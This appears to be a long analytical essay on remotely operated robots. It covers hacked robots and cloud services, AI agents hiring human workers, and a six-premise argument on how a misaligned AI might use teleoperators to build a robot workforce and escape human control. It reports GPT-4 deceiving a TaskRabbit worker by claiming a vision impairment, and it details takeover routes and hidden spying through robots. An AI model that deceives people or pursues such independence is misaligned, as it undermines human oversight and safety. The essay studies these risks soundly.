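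The attacking computer was on the same local network as the robot, and the Raven II didn't check where commands came from. The results show what can happen on an unprotected link, but they don't mean that surgical robots in hospitals are equally exposed. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) continues research on the same robot.

### Backdoor or careless maintenance feature?

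A deliberate backdoor is a hidden way in that the maker intends to use without the owner's permission. A maintenance feature lets the maker repair or update a robot remotely, and the maker is careless if it doesn't tell owners about the feature or protects it badly. Both can give the same access, so you often can't tell which one a robot has by inspecting it.

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the Go1, a four-legged robot from Unitree, came with an undocumented remote-access service that started automatically. Anyone with the right key could control the robot completely, according to AHA!'s security advisory *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the service's records listed 1,919 robots that had connected, but only two were still active.

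The researchers first told Unitree about their suspicion in December 2023 and published their findings in March 2025. Unitree cancelled the key two days later. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the company says hackers obtained the key illegally, it has shut the service down, and many robots have similar features. It also says its newer models use a more secure version.

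Unitree was clearly careless, but the evidence doesn't establish that it meant to spy on customers. The service was hidden and enrolled robots all over the world without asking their owners, which looks bad. But it was an ordinary commercial product for managing equipment remotely, and the researchers found an unfinished payment page, which suggests Unitree may have planned to sell remote access and then dropped the idea. Makris told Axios he couldn't tell whether the company had meant to spy on customers or had just been sloppy. The US congressman John Moolenaar called the service intentional, but the statement Axios quotes gives no evidence for that.

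The evidence about the data that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends to its maker is also mixed. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot reported to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. The reports covered the battery, the temperature and force at each joint, and which software was running, but a maker could use all of this for maintenance.

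The robot also has cameras and microphones, and the researchers argue that it could be used for spying, though they couldn't confirm that any sound or pictures left it. But the summary of a longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among what the robot sends. The shorter paper's caution seems better supported, though one of its figures is puzzling. Each five-minute report was under 5 kilobytes, but the paper gives a data rate of about 1 megabit a second on the same connection, more than 8,000 times what the reports needed. The higher rate could reflect a brief peak or some other kind of data.

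Unitree says it doesn't collect private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation, according to PC Gamer. Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest, because he founded a company that sells robot security. But he and his co-authors call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, so other commercial robots may be even less secure.

### Taking over a robot from nearby

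In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a more serious flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree robots. The Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids all shared the same built-in secret, so anyone within Bluetooth range who knew it could take complete control. The researchers warned that a compromised robot could then take over others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of. Nobody has published a count of the robots exposed.

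The researchers had contacted Unitree in May. The company told them that a fix would take quarters or years, according to BeyondMachines, and stopped replying in July. Nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Unitree handled the next report better. Olivier Laflamme found new flaws in the G1 EDU, a version for education and research, and reproduced them on four robots. One flaw let any customer logged in to Unitree's cloud service get the secret key to somebody else's robot. He also made one robot take over another, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree fixed the cloud service in July 2026, before he published his findings. An attacker now needs the owner's account or a key obtained earlier, as Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) explains.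 New robot software released on 1 September reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

### Reaching thousands of robots through the cloud

A flaw in a cloud service can expose far more machines, because the intruder doesn't have to be near them. Early in 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers recognised him as a customer but didn't check which vacuums were his. He found he could watch live video, turn on microphones and see floor plans from nearly 7,000 homes in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

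DJI says it had already found the problem itself in late January. But when it told The Verge that the flaw was fixed, thousands of vacuums were still responding to Azdoufal, DroneXL (2026) reports. A second patch closed the access by 11 February, according to Digitec.

Shark's vacuums had a similar problem. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that the digital certificate inside one vacuum, which should have identified only that machine, could be used to send commands to others. In one day he saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices, and about 674,000 of them replied in a way that suggested they could receive such commands. He tested actual control only on a second vacuum of his own, so the number an attacker could have taken over is unknown. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* points out that an attacker also had to take one vacuum apart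 first. The researcher reported the flaw in March, and SharkNinja fixed it on its servers in July.

These vacuums can't pick anything up. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, is closer to the robots that remote operators control. Three Spanish researchers found that someone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in. An intruder with an altered app could join a live session without the operator noticing, and another flaw let an intruder shut the operator out. No fix had been reported, according to a Spanish government advisory cited by Modern Robotics & A.I. The same article describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws had a confirmed fix.

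Researchers found all of these flaws, and there is little public evidence that criminals have used any of them. Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey that found no major documented cyberattack on humanoids. That may be because few humanoids do work worth interrupting. An intruder who only watches might also leave no sign.

### Defences and their cost

Most of these cases involved missing or badly designed checks. Authentication, which checks who is sending a command, would have stopped the researchers who took over the Raven II. DJI authenticated Azdoufal, but it also needed to check which robots he was allowed to use. Adding that check takes a maker some engineering time and barely affects the operator.

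Encryption stops outsiders from watching the video or changing commands unnoticed. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the data passing between operator and robot, processor load did not noticeably increase and memory use rose by about 3 megabytes. They worried that encrypting all the video would slow it down too much, but ordinary video calls are now routinely encrypted, so that worry is out of date for most robots.

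Signed commands can protect a robot even when an intruder is inside the maker's cloud, where encryption between the operator and the cloud doesn't help. The operator's computer adds to each command a code that only it can produce, and the robot rejects copies of old commands and any command without a valid code. A 32-byte code on 100 commands a second adds about 26 kilobits a second, very little next to the video. The harder part is managing the secret keys, because each robot has to be updated whenever an operator joins or leaves. Signing software updates protects the robot from fake ones in the same way, unless someone steals the maker's signing key.

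Owners can also reduce the number of ways an attacker can get in. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off, IEEE Spectrum reports. A remotely operated robot can't be completely isolated, but a shop can let it connect only to the control room and the few other services it needs.

Other defences limit the harm after an intruder gets in. Software on the robot can cap its speed and force and keep its arm inside the shelf area, whoever is in control. If the limits are too tight, the operator can't reach some fallen bottles and a shop assistant has to pick them up. An attacker can also keep a robot stopped by making it exceed a limit, as the Raven II shows.

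A physical stop button cuts power to the motors without relying on the network or the robot's main software. Someone nearby has to press it, and a humanoid may fall over when its motors stop.

Logs can show what happened, as long as the intruder can't change them. The shop should therefore keep its own record of who connected and when, separate from the maker's and the contractor's. This record would take hardly any storage, but video would take about 7 gigabytes an hour at 16 megabits a second. Keeping video from a home would also create another collection of private recordings to protect.

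### Why a stolen account looks like ordinary work

The checks on commands won't detect a thief who logs in as a real operator, because the operator's account is allowed to control the robot and the commands are valid and correctly signed. The thief's movements aren't a reliable clue either, because one rescue may look nothing like the last. Recordings would show an arm picking things up, as it does in normal work.

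Stolen logins are a common problem in cloud computing. Lichtenberg reports that in a survey by the security company Thales, 67% of organisations that had suffered attacks on their cloud systems said credential theft was used against the systems that manage them. Thales sells protection against this, so the figure needs some caution.

An employer can require operators to log in with a small hardware key as well as a password. At about $30 each, keys for Astro Robotics' 60 operators would cost $1,800, or six to seven months of one operator's pay. The keys wouldn't stop an operator from lending out her account or misusing it herself. The people who run the system may have wider access than the operators. TechSpot makes this point about employees of smart-home companies. It also applies to control-room supervisors in any country, although American senators have worried mainly about staff overseas.

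The circumstances of a session may reveal a takeover better than the movements made during it. A login outside the operator's shift is suspicious, as is a connection to a robot that hasn't sent a help request. The strictest rule would let operators connect only after such a request, but then nobody could step in when a robot fails to detect its own error.

### Seizing robots and hiring operators

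A flaw in a cloud service could give an intruder thousands of robots in a day, while an employer has to recruit and train operators a few at a time. But those robots would be less useful than their number suggests, because their owners have already placed them for other jobs. Someone who seized 300 restocking arms, for example, could move drinks around in 300 back rooms. Most humanoids aren't in useful places for an intruder either. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relays a report that 74% of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and developers, so many of those robots probably have engineers nearby.

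Physical work is also hard to hide from the owner. If an arm stops filling the shelf, a shop assistant will notice the gap and can unplug the arm. The maker can then close the flaw for every robot at once, as SharkNinja did. Hired operators can carry on for years if the customer pays and the work seems normal. They can do the work openly and need to hide only who it is for, if the customer wants that. But hiring leaves records of contracts and payments, and the operators may start asking questions.

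An intruder can spy through a robot for much longer than they can make it work for them, because its camera can send pictures while the robot does its usual job. More than 15 months passed between the first public suspicion about the Go1's remote-access service and the day Unitree cancelled the key. An intruder, whether a person or an AI system, might therefore stay hidden for a long time while collecting recordings to train a policy, whereas using the robots to build a wall would take them away from their owners' work.

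## AI systems that already hire people for physical work

AI agents, which are AI systems that can use software and spend money to carry out a task, have already recruited, instructed and paid human workers. In the best-documented cases, people set up the accounts, supplied the money and stepped in when something went wrong.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the first well-known case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether an early version of GPT-4 could act independently. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the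 puzzle.

The model wrote the messages and made up the excuse, but it couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands, such as opening a page or typing into a box. The researchers know that it chose to hide what it was because they had asked it to reason out loud. The episode shows that a 2023 model could persuade someone to do a small job under false pretences, but not that it could have found and hired that person by itself.

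### RentAHuman: many workers, few jobs

Today's agents can use websites themselves, and RentAHuman is designed for them to hire people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how a booking works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them or advertise the job as a "bounty". The site holds the payment while the person works. The worker then uploads a photo stamped with the time or place, the agent checks it against the instructions, and the site releases the money in cryptocurrency or through an ordinary payment service.

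The jobs have been varied and often odd. Semafor lists counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* adds $100 for holding a sign that says an AI paid for it, and $5 for photos of things an AI might find fascinating. In Semafor's most practical example, an agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more.

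Far more people signed up than there were jobs. In the first days the site claimed 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Becher reports that by 11 March more than 590,000 people had signed up and 11,300 jobs were on offer, or one for every 52 people. Tani said workers had completed over 5,500 jobs. Even if a different person did each job, fewer than one in 100 registered workers had done any.

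The site's early income may have come mostly from these job-seekers. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the startup on the website of its investor Y Combinator, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, while those who hire pay a cut of each job but no subscription. About 2,000 verified workers would account for all $20,000.

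The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied for jobs instead, as The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes. He got no answer about a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He then accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, but his contact changed the meeting place while he was on the way, then told him the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job had turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

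One reporter's two days on the site can't show how it works for everyone, but other accounts are similar. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco that attracted 30 applicants and was still not done two days later. It is also hard to know how many customers are really software. Becher relays Rogers' finding that human founders were closely directing some supposedly independent agents. Much of this evidence fits the complaint in Wilkins' *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*

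RentAHuman has since looked for more ordinary customers. In December 2026 the company claimed over 787,000 profiles on its home page and offered user testing, sign campaigns and data collection. Customers can choose workers themselves or let their AI agents do it, so a completed job may not involve an AI employer. According to the Y Combinator profile, people have recorded household chores through the site to train robots, and AI and robotics companies use it to collect data. The profile also mentions an "AI-managed laundromat", a company claim that has not been independently reported. It doesn't include details of what the AI managed, how much people helped or whether the business made money.

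### A shop and a café with AI managers

Much better evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. It took a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, had to open the shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, selling books, candles and branded clothes.

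Luna recruited the staff. It took about five minutes to set up profiles on job sites and post the advertisement, and about 100 people applied, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Luna interviewed around 20 of them by video call, with its camera off, for 5 to 15 minutes each. It didn't always mention that it was an AI, and many applicants thought they were talking to a person. When one applicant asked about the camera, Luna told her it was an AI and had no face. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

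Luna was less reliable once it had staff. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026). Success reports that it set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. It also watched the staff through security cameras and changed the employee handbook after seeing someone look at a phone during a quiet hour. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers themselves kept it in mind, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

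In August the lab announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People handled much of the dismissal, which made the news as the first time an AI had fired a person. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so the lateness continued for months. The lab told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to think again, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

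Luna then became too hasty. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that it wanted to replace the worker with someone who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified. Luna was still too lenient when it ran on newer models. In July, when it ran on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

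After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the budget was left. Rent alone would be $37,500 over that time, so a human manager might have lost money there too. The lab also paid Anthropic about $20,000 to run Luna, or $4,000 a month, which would pay 13 to 16 of the robot operators in Manila. Luna did the buying, pricing and bookkeeping as well as supervising staff. An employer who wanted an AI only to supervise people would need it to supervise a lot of them to justify that cost.

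Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona that initially ran on Google's Gemini. A lab employee told Euronews (2026) that Mona applied for the permits, advertised for baristas and interviewed them by phone. Its instructions often made little sense to the staff. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff said the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the lab's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that by November, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food to avoid waste, and hungry customers were leaving.

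### Which steps of hiring agents can do

Agents are best at the beginning of the hiring process. The table covers RentAHuman and the two Andon Labs businesses.

| Step | What agents have done | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Advertised, interviewed and chose staff; searched a directory | Set up the agent and its access |
| Instruct | Wrote job descriptions, rotas and daily messages | Pointed out missing shifts and impossible orders |
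| Verify | Checked photos and camera footage | Noticed problems that the agent had excused |
| Pay | Released payments for single jobs | Supplied the money; guaranteed the shop staff's wages |
| Dismiss | Recommended it, after prompting | Raised the issue, reviewed the decision and carried it out |
| Answer to the law | Nothing | Acted as the legal employer |

An agent can do the first two steps without help, though often badly. It can also check and pay for a simple job if someone has given it money and the result is visible in a photo. None of these cases shows an agent managing a difficult employee for months on its own.

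The lab's interventions make it hard to judge what Luna would have done alone. Software constantly checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the lab when it breaks a rule, so that the lab can step in. This is a sensible way to protect the staff, but it means that some mistakes were stopped before their full effects could be seen. Many of Luna's failures, however, came from poor memory. A developer could reduce those without a more intelligent model by adding a calendar, a staff database and a program that flags every late arrival.

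### Why remote operation suits a software employer

Much of what went wrong in the shop and the café happened because the AI couldn't see or measure the work properly. In remote robot operation, the instructions, the work and the evidence all pass through a computer. Telexistence's robots already get their tasks from cloud software. An operator in Manila who is asked to pick up a can doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI agent wrote the request.

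An agent could also choose operators by testing them instead of interviewing them for ten minutes. It could have each applicant move 20 bottles with the same robot, then compare their times and how many bottles they dropped. After hiring them, it could also use the login records to track lateness. A simple program could have counted 17 late logins without a reminder.

Checking would still be imperfect. A camera may show a bottle standing on the shelf but miss a crack in its base, and the robot's records can't show how tightly a screw holds unless it has a suitable sensor. The agent would also need people near the robot. It might find them through RentAHuman, but the parcel that nobody collected for two days suggests that help for a jammed robot might take a long time to arrive.

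### What still needs a legal person

A legal person is a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts and go to court. No major legal system counts an AI system as one, but software can still make a contract on someone's behalf. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000, for example, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. Andon Labs therefore owes the money for any candles Luna orders.

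Banks have to identify their customers, so an agent normally uses an account that belongs to a person or company. Mona had trouble in Sweden because many suppliers asked for BankID, a digital identity that only a human can hold. Vedomosti reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. Cryptocurrency avoids some of the difficulty, since software can control a digital wallet without a bank. A wallet may be enough to pay a freelancer for an hour of work, but most landlords and robot leasing companies want a customer they can identify and sue.

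Premises are even harder for an AI to secure. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A subsidiary of Andon Labs owns the business, and the lab formally employs everyone who works there. Stan (2026) notes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that this was deliberate, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

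A company could in principle give an AI much more control than this. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this, and no court is known to have accepted it. A company whose human owner approves whatever the AI proposes would give the AI similar control and raise fewer legal doubts.

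An agent could avoid most of these obstacles by buying a service instead of hiring operators itself. A contractor like Astro Robotics would recruit, pay and dismiss the operators and follow Philippine employment law. The agent would only have to agree to terms and pay the bill on behalf of some person or company. This removes the steps that Luna found hardest, but the bill would include the contractor's profit, and the contractor might ask questions about its customer.

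### No known case with robot operators

No AI agent is publicly known to have hired robot teleoperators on its own behalf. The reports on RentAHuman and Andon Labs describe people who worked with their own hands, and RentAHuman's home page doesn't list teleoperation among its services. The closest case is the site's work for robotics companies, in which people record chores to train robots. Such a hire could easily go unnoticed, because an agent that booked operators through a company account would look like any other customer.

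The service such an agent would need is already on sale. Tau Robotics, a Californian startup, charges $30 an hour for a humanoid that vacuums floors, wipes kitchen counters and takes out the rubbish (Broderick, 2026, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*). A person was controlling the robot remotely when a San Francisco woman tried the service, and she thought it did a solid job (De La Cruz, 2026, *Present-Day Developments*). An agent with a payment card might be able to book the same visit, but somebody would have to let the robot into the home.

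## Whether an AI could use remote operators to build its own robot workforce

An AI agent that hired Tau Robotics for an afternoon would get a clean kitchen, but Tau would keep the robot. An AI that wanted its own robot workforce would need to keep the robots and the recordings, and would have to go on hiring operators until the robots could do without them. The argument that it could do this has six premises:

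1. The AI wants physical work that it can't do itself.
2. It can buy, rent or otherwise get control of robots.
3. It can hire people to operate them remotely.
4. The operators' work produces recordings that can train a policy.
5. Policies trained this way let the robots work with less and less human control.
6. Eventually the AI needs so few people that they could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

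A company with ordinary aims can satisfy the first five. Telexistence, for example, already has robots, remote operators and a plan to use recordings of the operators' work to automate it. But it has no reason to want independence from people in general, because it depends on customers, suppliers and shop staff, and a court can fine it.

A misaligned AI would have an extra motive to seek that independence and a reason to hide it. Cotra and Lee discuss AI systems that could keep themselves running if everyone died in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and Cotra thinks AI systems would need this ability to carry out human extinction. Davidson and Hadshar note in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that many routes to an AI takeover involve an AI controlling new physical infrastructure. But misalignment doesn't make robots more skilful. A misaligned AI's robots would make errors such as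 dropping cans as often as Telexistence's do, so evidence from ordinary companies is a good guide to whether the first five premises hold.

### Between AI-directed workers and robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar, who call their paper a rough research note, expect physical production to speed up in three stages once AI can do most thinking work. First, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and advising them in real time. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, atomic-scale machines do the building.

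They estimate that AI direction could increase physical output about tenfold. Better individual workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again. Once robots build robots, their number might double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

Teleoperation combines the first two stages, because a person still does the work, but through a machine that may later work alone. Davidson and Hadshar don't mention teleoperation when they describe the stages, but they expect people's share of physical work to fall gradually as robots improve. The human share measures this for a single fleet. Their estimate also leaves out the time lost when people work through robots. It has better workers and better organisation together multiplying output by six, and that whole gain would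 be lost if an operator took seven times as long as someone working by hand.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that robot hardware is already good enough and lacks only a competent controller, because people have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the 1940s. He also mentions that robots are learning to fold laundry from recordings of teleoperation. But he treats human operators as an old workaround and doesn't suggest that an AI would hire them. Cotra and Lee discuss AI directing people on site. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI-controlled robots, exclude AI that acts through people from their subject. No existing discussion therefore seems to make the full six-step argument.

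### What 10,000 robots would need

Suppose an AI has 10,000 humanoids that each work 20 hours a day. Controlling them remotely all the time would take 25,000 eight-hour operator shifts a day. If people controlled them only 4% of the time, it would take 1,000 shifts, and at 0.5% it would take 125. Paying 25,000 operators $300 a month, about the Manila rate, would cost $7.5 million a month, ignoring days off. Buying the robots at $20,000 each would cost $200 million.

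The robots are the larger expense at first, since the operators' pay would take 27 months to reach the robots' $200 million price. But at the rate of wear assumed earlier, robots that work 20 hours a day last only two years, so replacing them would cost $8.3 million a month, slightly more than the operators. At a human share of 4%, the operators would cost only $300,000 a month, and nearly all the money would go on robots.

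With full teleoperation, finding and training the operators would probably be harder than paying them. Astro Robotics took about two years to grow from just over 30 employees to 60, and this fleet would need more than 400 times as many people. That is still only about 1.3% of the Philippine outsourcing workforce, so a large outsourcing company might be able to find and train them in a year or two, though nobody has tried. The robots might also be hard to get. Cotra estimates that manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so an order for 10,000 could take a large part of a year's supply.

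The amount of data would soon stop being a problem. With full teleoperation, the fleet would record 200,000 hours a day, ten times the estimated total of all public robot data. Even if most of it were useless, the AI would soon have more hours than any robotics company has reported. It would then need more variety and more examples of rare failures, which take longer to collect.

The speed of the transition therefore matters most. If the human share fell to 4% after three months, the AI would have spent $22.5 million on operators, about a ninth of the price of the robots. If the robots still needed constant control after two years, it would have spent $180 million on operators and would have to buy a new fleet.

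Changing the assumptions can change which input costs more:

| Change | Operators' pay a month, full teleoperation | Operators' pay a month, 4% human share | Replacing robots, a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 million | $300,000 | $8.3 million |
| Robots cost $5,000 | $7.5 million | $300,000 | $2.1 million |
| Operators earn Tokyo's minimum wage | $48 million | $1.9 million | $8.3 million |
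| Robots last four years | $7.5 million | $300,000 | $4.2 million |

In every row, operators cost less than robots once the human share reaches 4%. This remains true even if operators are busy only 70% of the time, which would raise the number of shifts from 1,000 to about 1,430.

A workforce that is meant to grow also has to pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot works as fast as the person and needs no operator. If an operator in Manila controlled it and took seven times as long as the worker, each hour would produce work worth $4.29 and cost $1.50 in pay, so the robot would need 64 weeks to pay for itself, even without repairs. If the worker it replaced cost only $8 an hour, the robot would lose money for as long as the operator controlled it.

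### Why not hire people on site?

An AI that only wanted a warehouse built should hire builders rather than remote operators. If those 25,000 operators take seven times as long as people working by hand, they do the work of about 3,600 people on site. Those people would cost $1.1 million a month at Manila pay, or $6.9 million at Tokyo's minimum wage. Even the higher figure is less than the operators cost, and builders wouldn't need $200 million worth of robots.

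If an AI wants recordings to train its robots as well as a warehouse, it could get most of its training data from the people who do its physical work by hand. They can wear cameras while they work at full speed, and policies trained on such video, like those in the *EgoScale* study, need only a little robot data. The AI could then hire a few hundred operators to adapt the policies to its robots.

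Dangerous or remote sites are an exception, and an AI might also accept years of losses to have machines that won't quit or ask questions. A company's investors would be less patient, although some do fund robot makers on the promise of later profits. But for most work, it is cheapest to start with people on site and bring in robots as their policies become good enough. Remote operators would then mostly handle the robots' failures, as they do in Manila.

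### How many people an AI civilisation would need

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI will be able to sustain itself and keep growing without people. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

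They disagree partly about whether software or bodies hold robots back. Cotra thinks software is the larger obstacle, so a better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hands are too crude and the robots break too easily. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed.

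Cotra also suggests an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces keep an AI population going by following its instructions. Lee agrees that AI could direct people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Even if robots did 99% of a job, people would have to do the rest, and the work is spread all over the world. If the AI needed a mineral from Chile, someone would have to be at the mine there.

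Teleoperation weakens this point about location. An operator in Manila could free a jammed machine in Chile, then help a robot in Taiwan a minute later, so the AI wouldn't need a separate person at each site for the rare moments when software fails. But somebody still has to repair the robots on site. The table shows the shifts needed each day if robots work 20 hours a day and each on-site attendant looks after 20 of them.

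| People | 10,000 robots | 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, full teleoperation | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| Operators, 4% human share | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Operators, 0.5% human share | 125 | 12,500 |
| On-site attendants | 1,250 | 125,000 |

At a human share of 4%, the fleet needs more attendants than operators, and at 0.5% it needs ten times as many. Running a million robots with fewer than 10,000 people per day would require each person to look after more than 250 robots, including all rescues and repairs. That total excludes the people who mine the metal, make the motors and run the power stations.

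Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week of work. If a million robots each broke down once a week and took two hours to fix, repairs alone would need nearly 36,000 shifts a day. Current hardware fails often. Of 300 robot tests by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robot software, 25 ended because an arm overheated, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

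Robots might eventually repair each other. Alt and colleagues count this among the risks of advanced robots, because machines that can maintain and copy themselves are harder for people to control. An AI could also design robots with arms that detach as a unit, so that a clumsy machine could swap them and send the broken ones to a workshop. Either approach would reduce the number of attendants needed, but the cases described earlier, from Fukushima to underwater vehicles, relied on people to fix the machines.

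Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for an AI takeover. Remote operation would make such a group easier to assemble because the operators could live anywhere, though the attendants would still have to live near the robots.

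### If the AI can control the robots itself

An AI that could control robots well wouldn't need to hire operators. In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT professor Isola (2026) expects language models to use robots the way they already use web search and computers. Isola points out that such a model runs in the cloud and isn't built for one type of robot, so any robot with an internet connection could become more capable without new hardware. The effect could be large, because most industrial robots in use today follow scripted or teleoperated routines, according to Epoch AI.

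Language models improved quickly at controlling robots in 2026. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported tests at Anthropic in which models directly controlled a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none, even though the simulation paused to give them time to respond. A policy trained for robots scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

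Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Understanding Robots reports that Astra succeeded 95% of the time in Robocurve's test of putting a block in a bowl, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Astra also briefly led the ranking in *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies. But it did best on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a few more precision tasks in the benchmark could have put a different model first.

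A test published in November shows that AI models still struggle with parts of the operator's job. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine models control of a simulated Unitree G1, with separate software to keep it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and was perfect at playing a toy piano and fitting parts on a conveyor. But the nine models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. The models had trouble grasping objects. Whenever one managed to put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

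A person can do better with similar equipment, since NEO's operator loaded a dishwasher, though slowly. The comparison is loose because that was a different robot in a real kitchen, but it suggests that hired operators could currently supply the hand skills these models lack.

Remote operators would also be much cheaper than having an AI model control the robots itself. After Robocurve gave Astra better tools for controlling a real pair of arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts. The typical attempt took four minutes, and running the model cost an average of $12.72 per attempt, Laurente-Ticong reports. That is about $190 an hour, more than 120 times what a Manila operator earns. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) gives a lower figure of about $5 per attempt for a different task.

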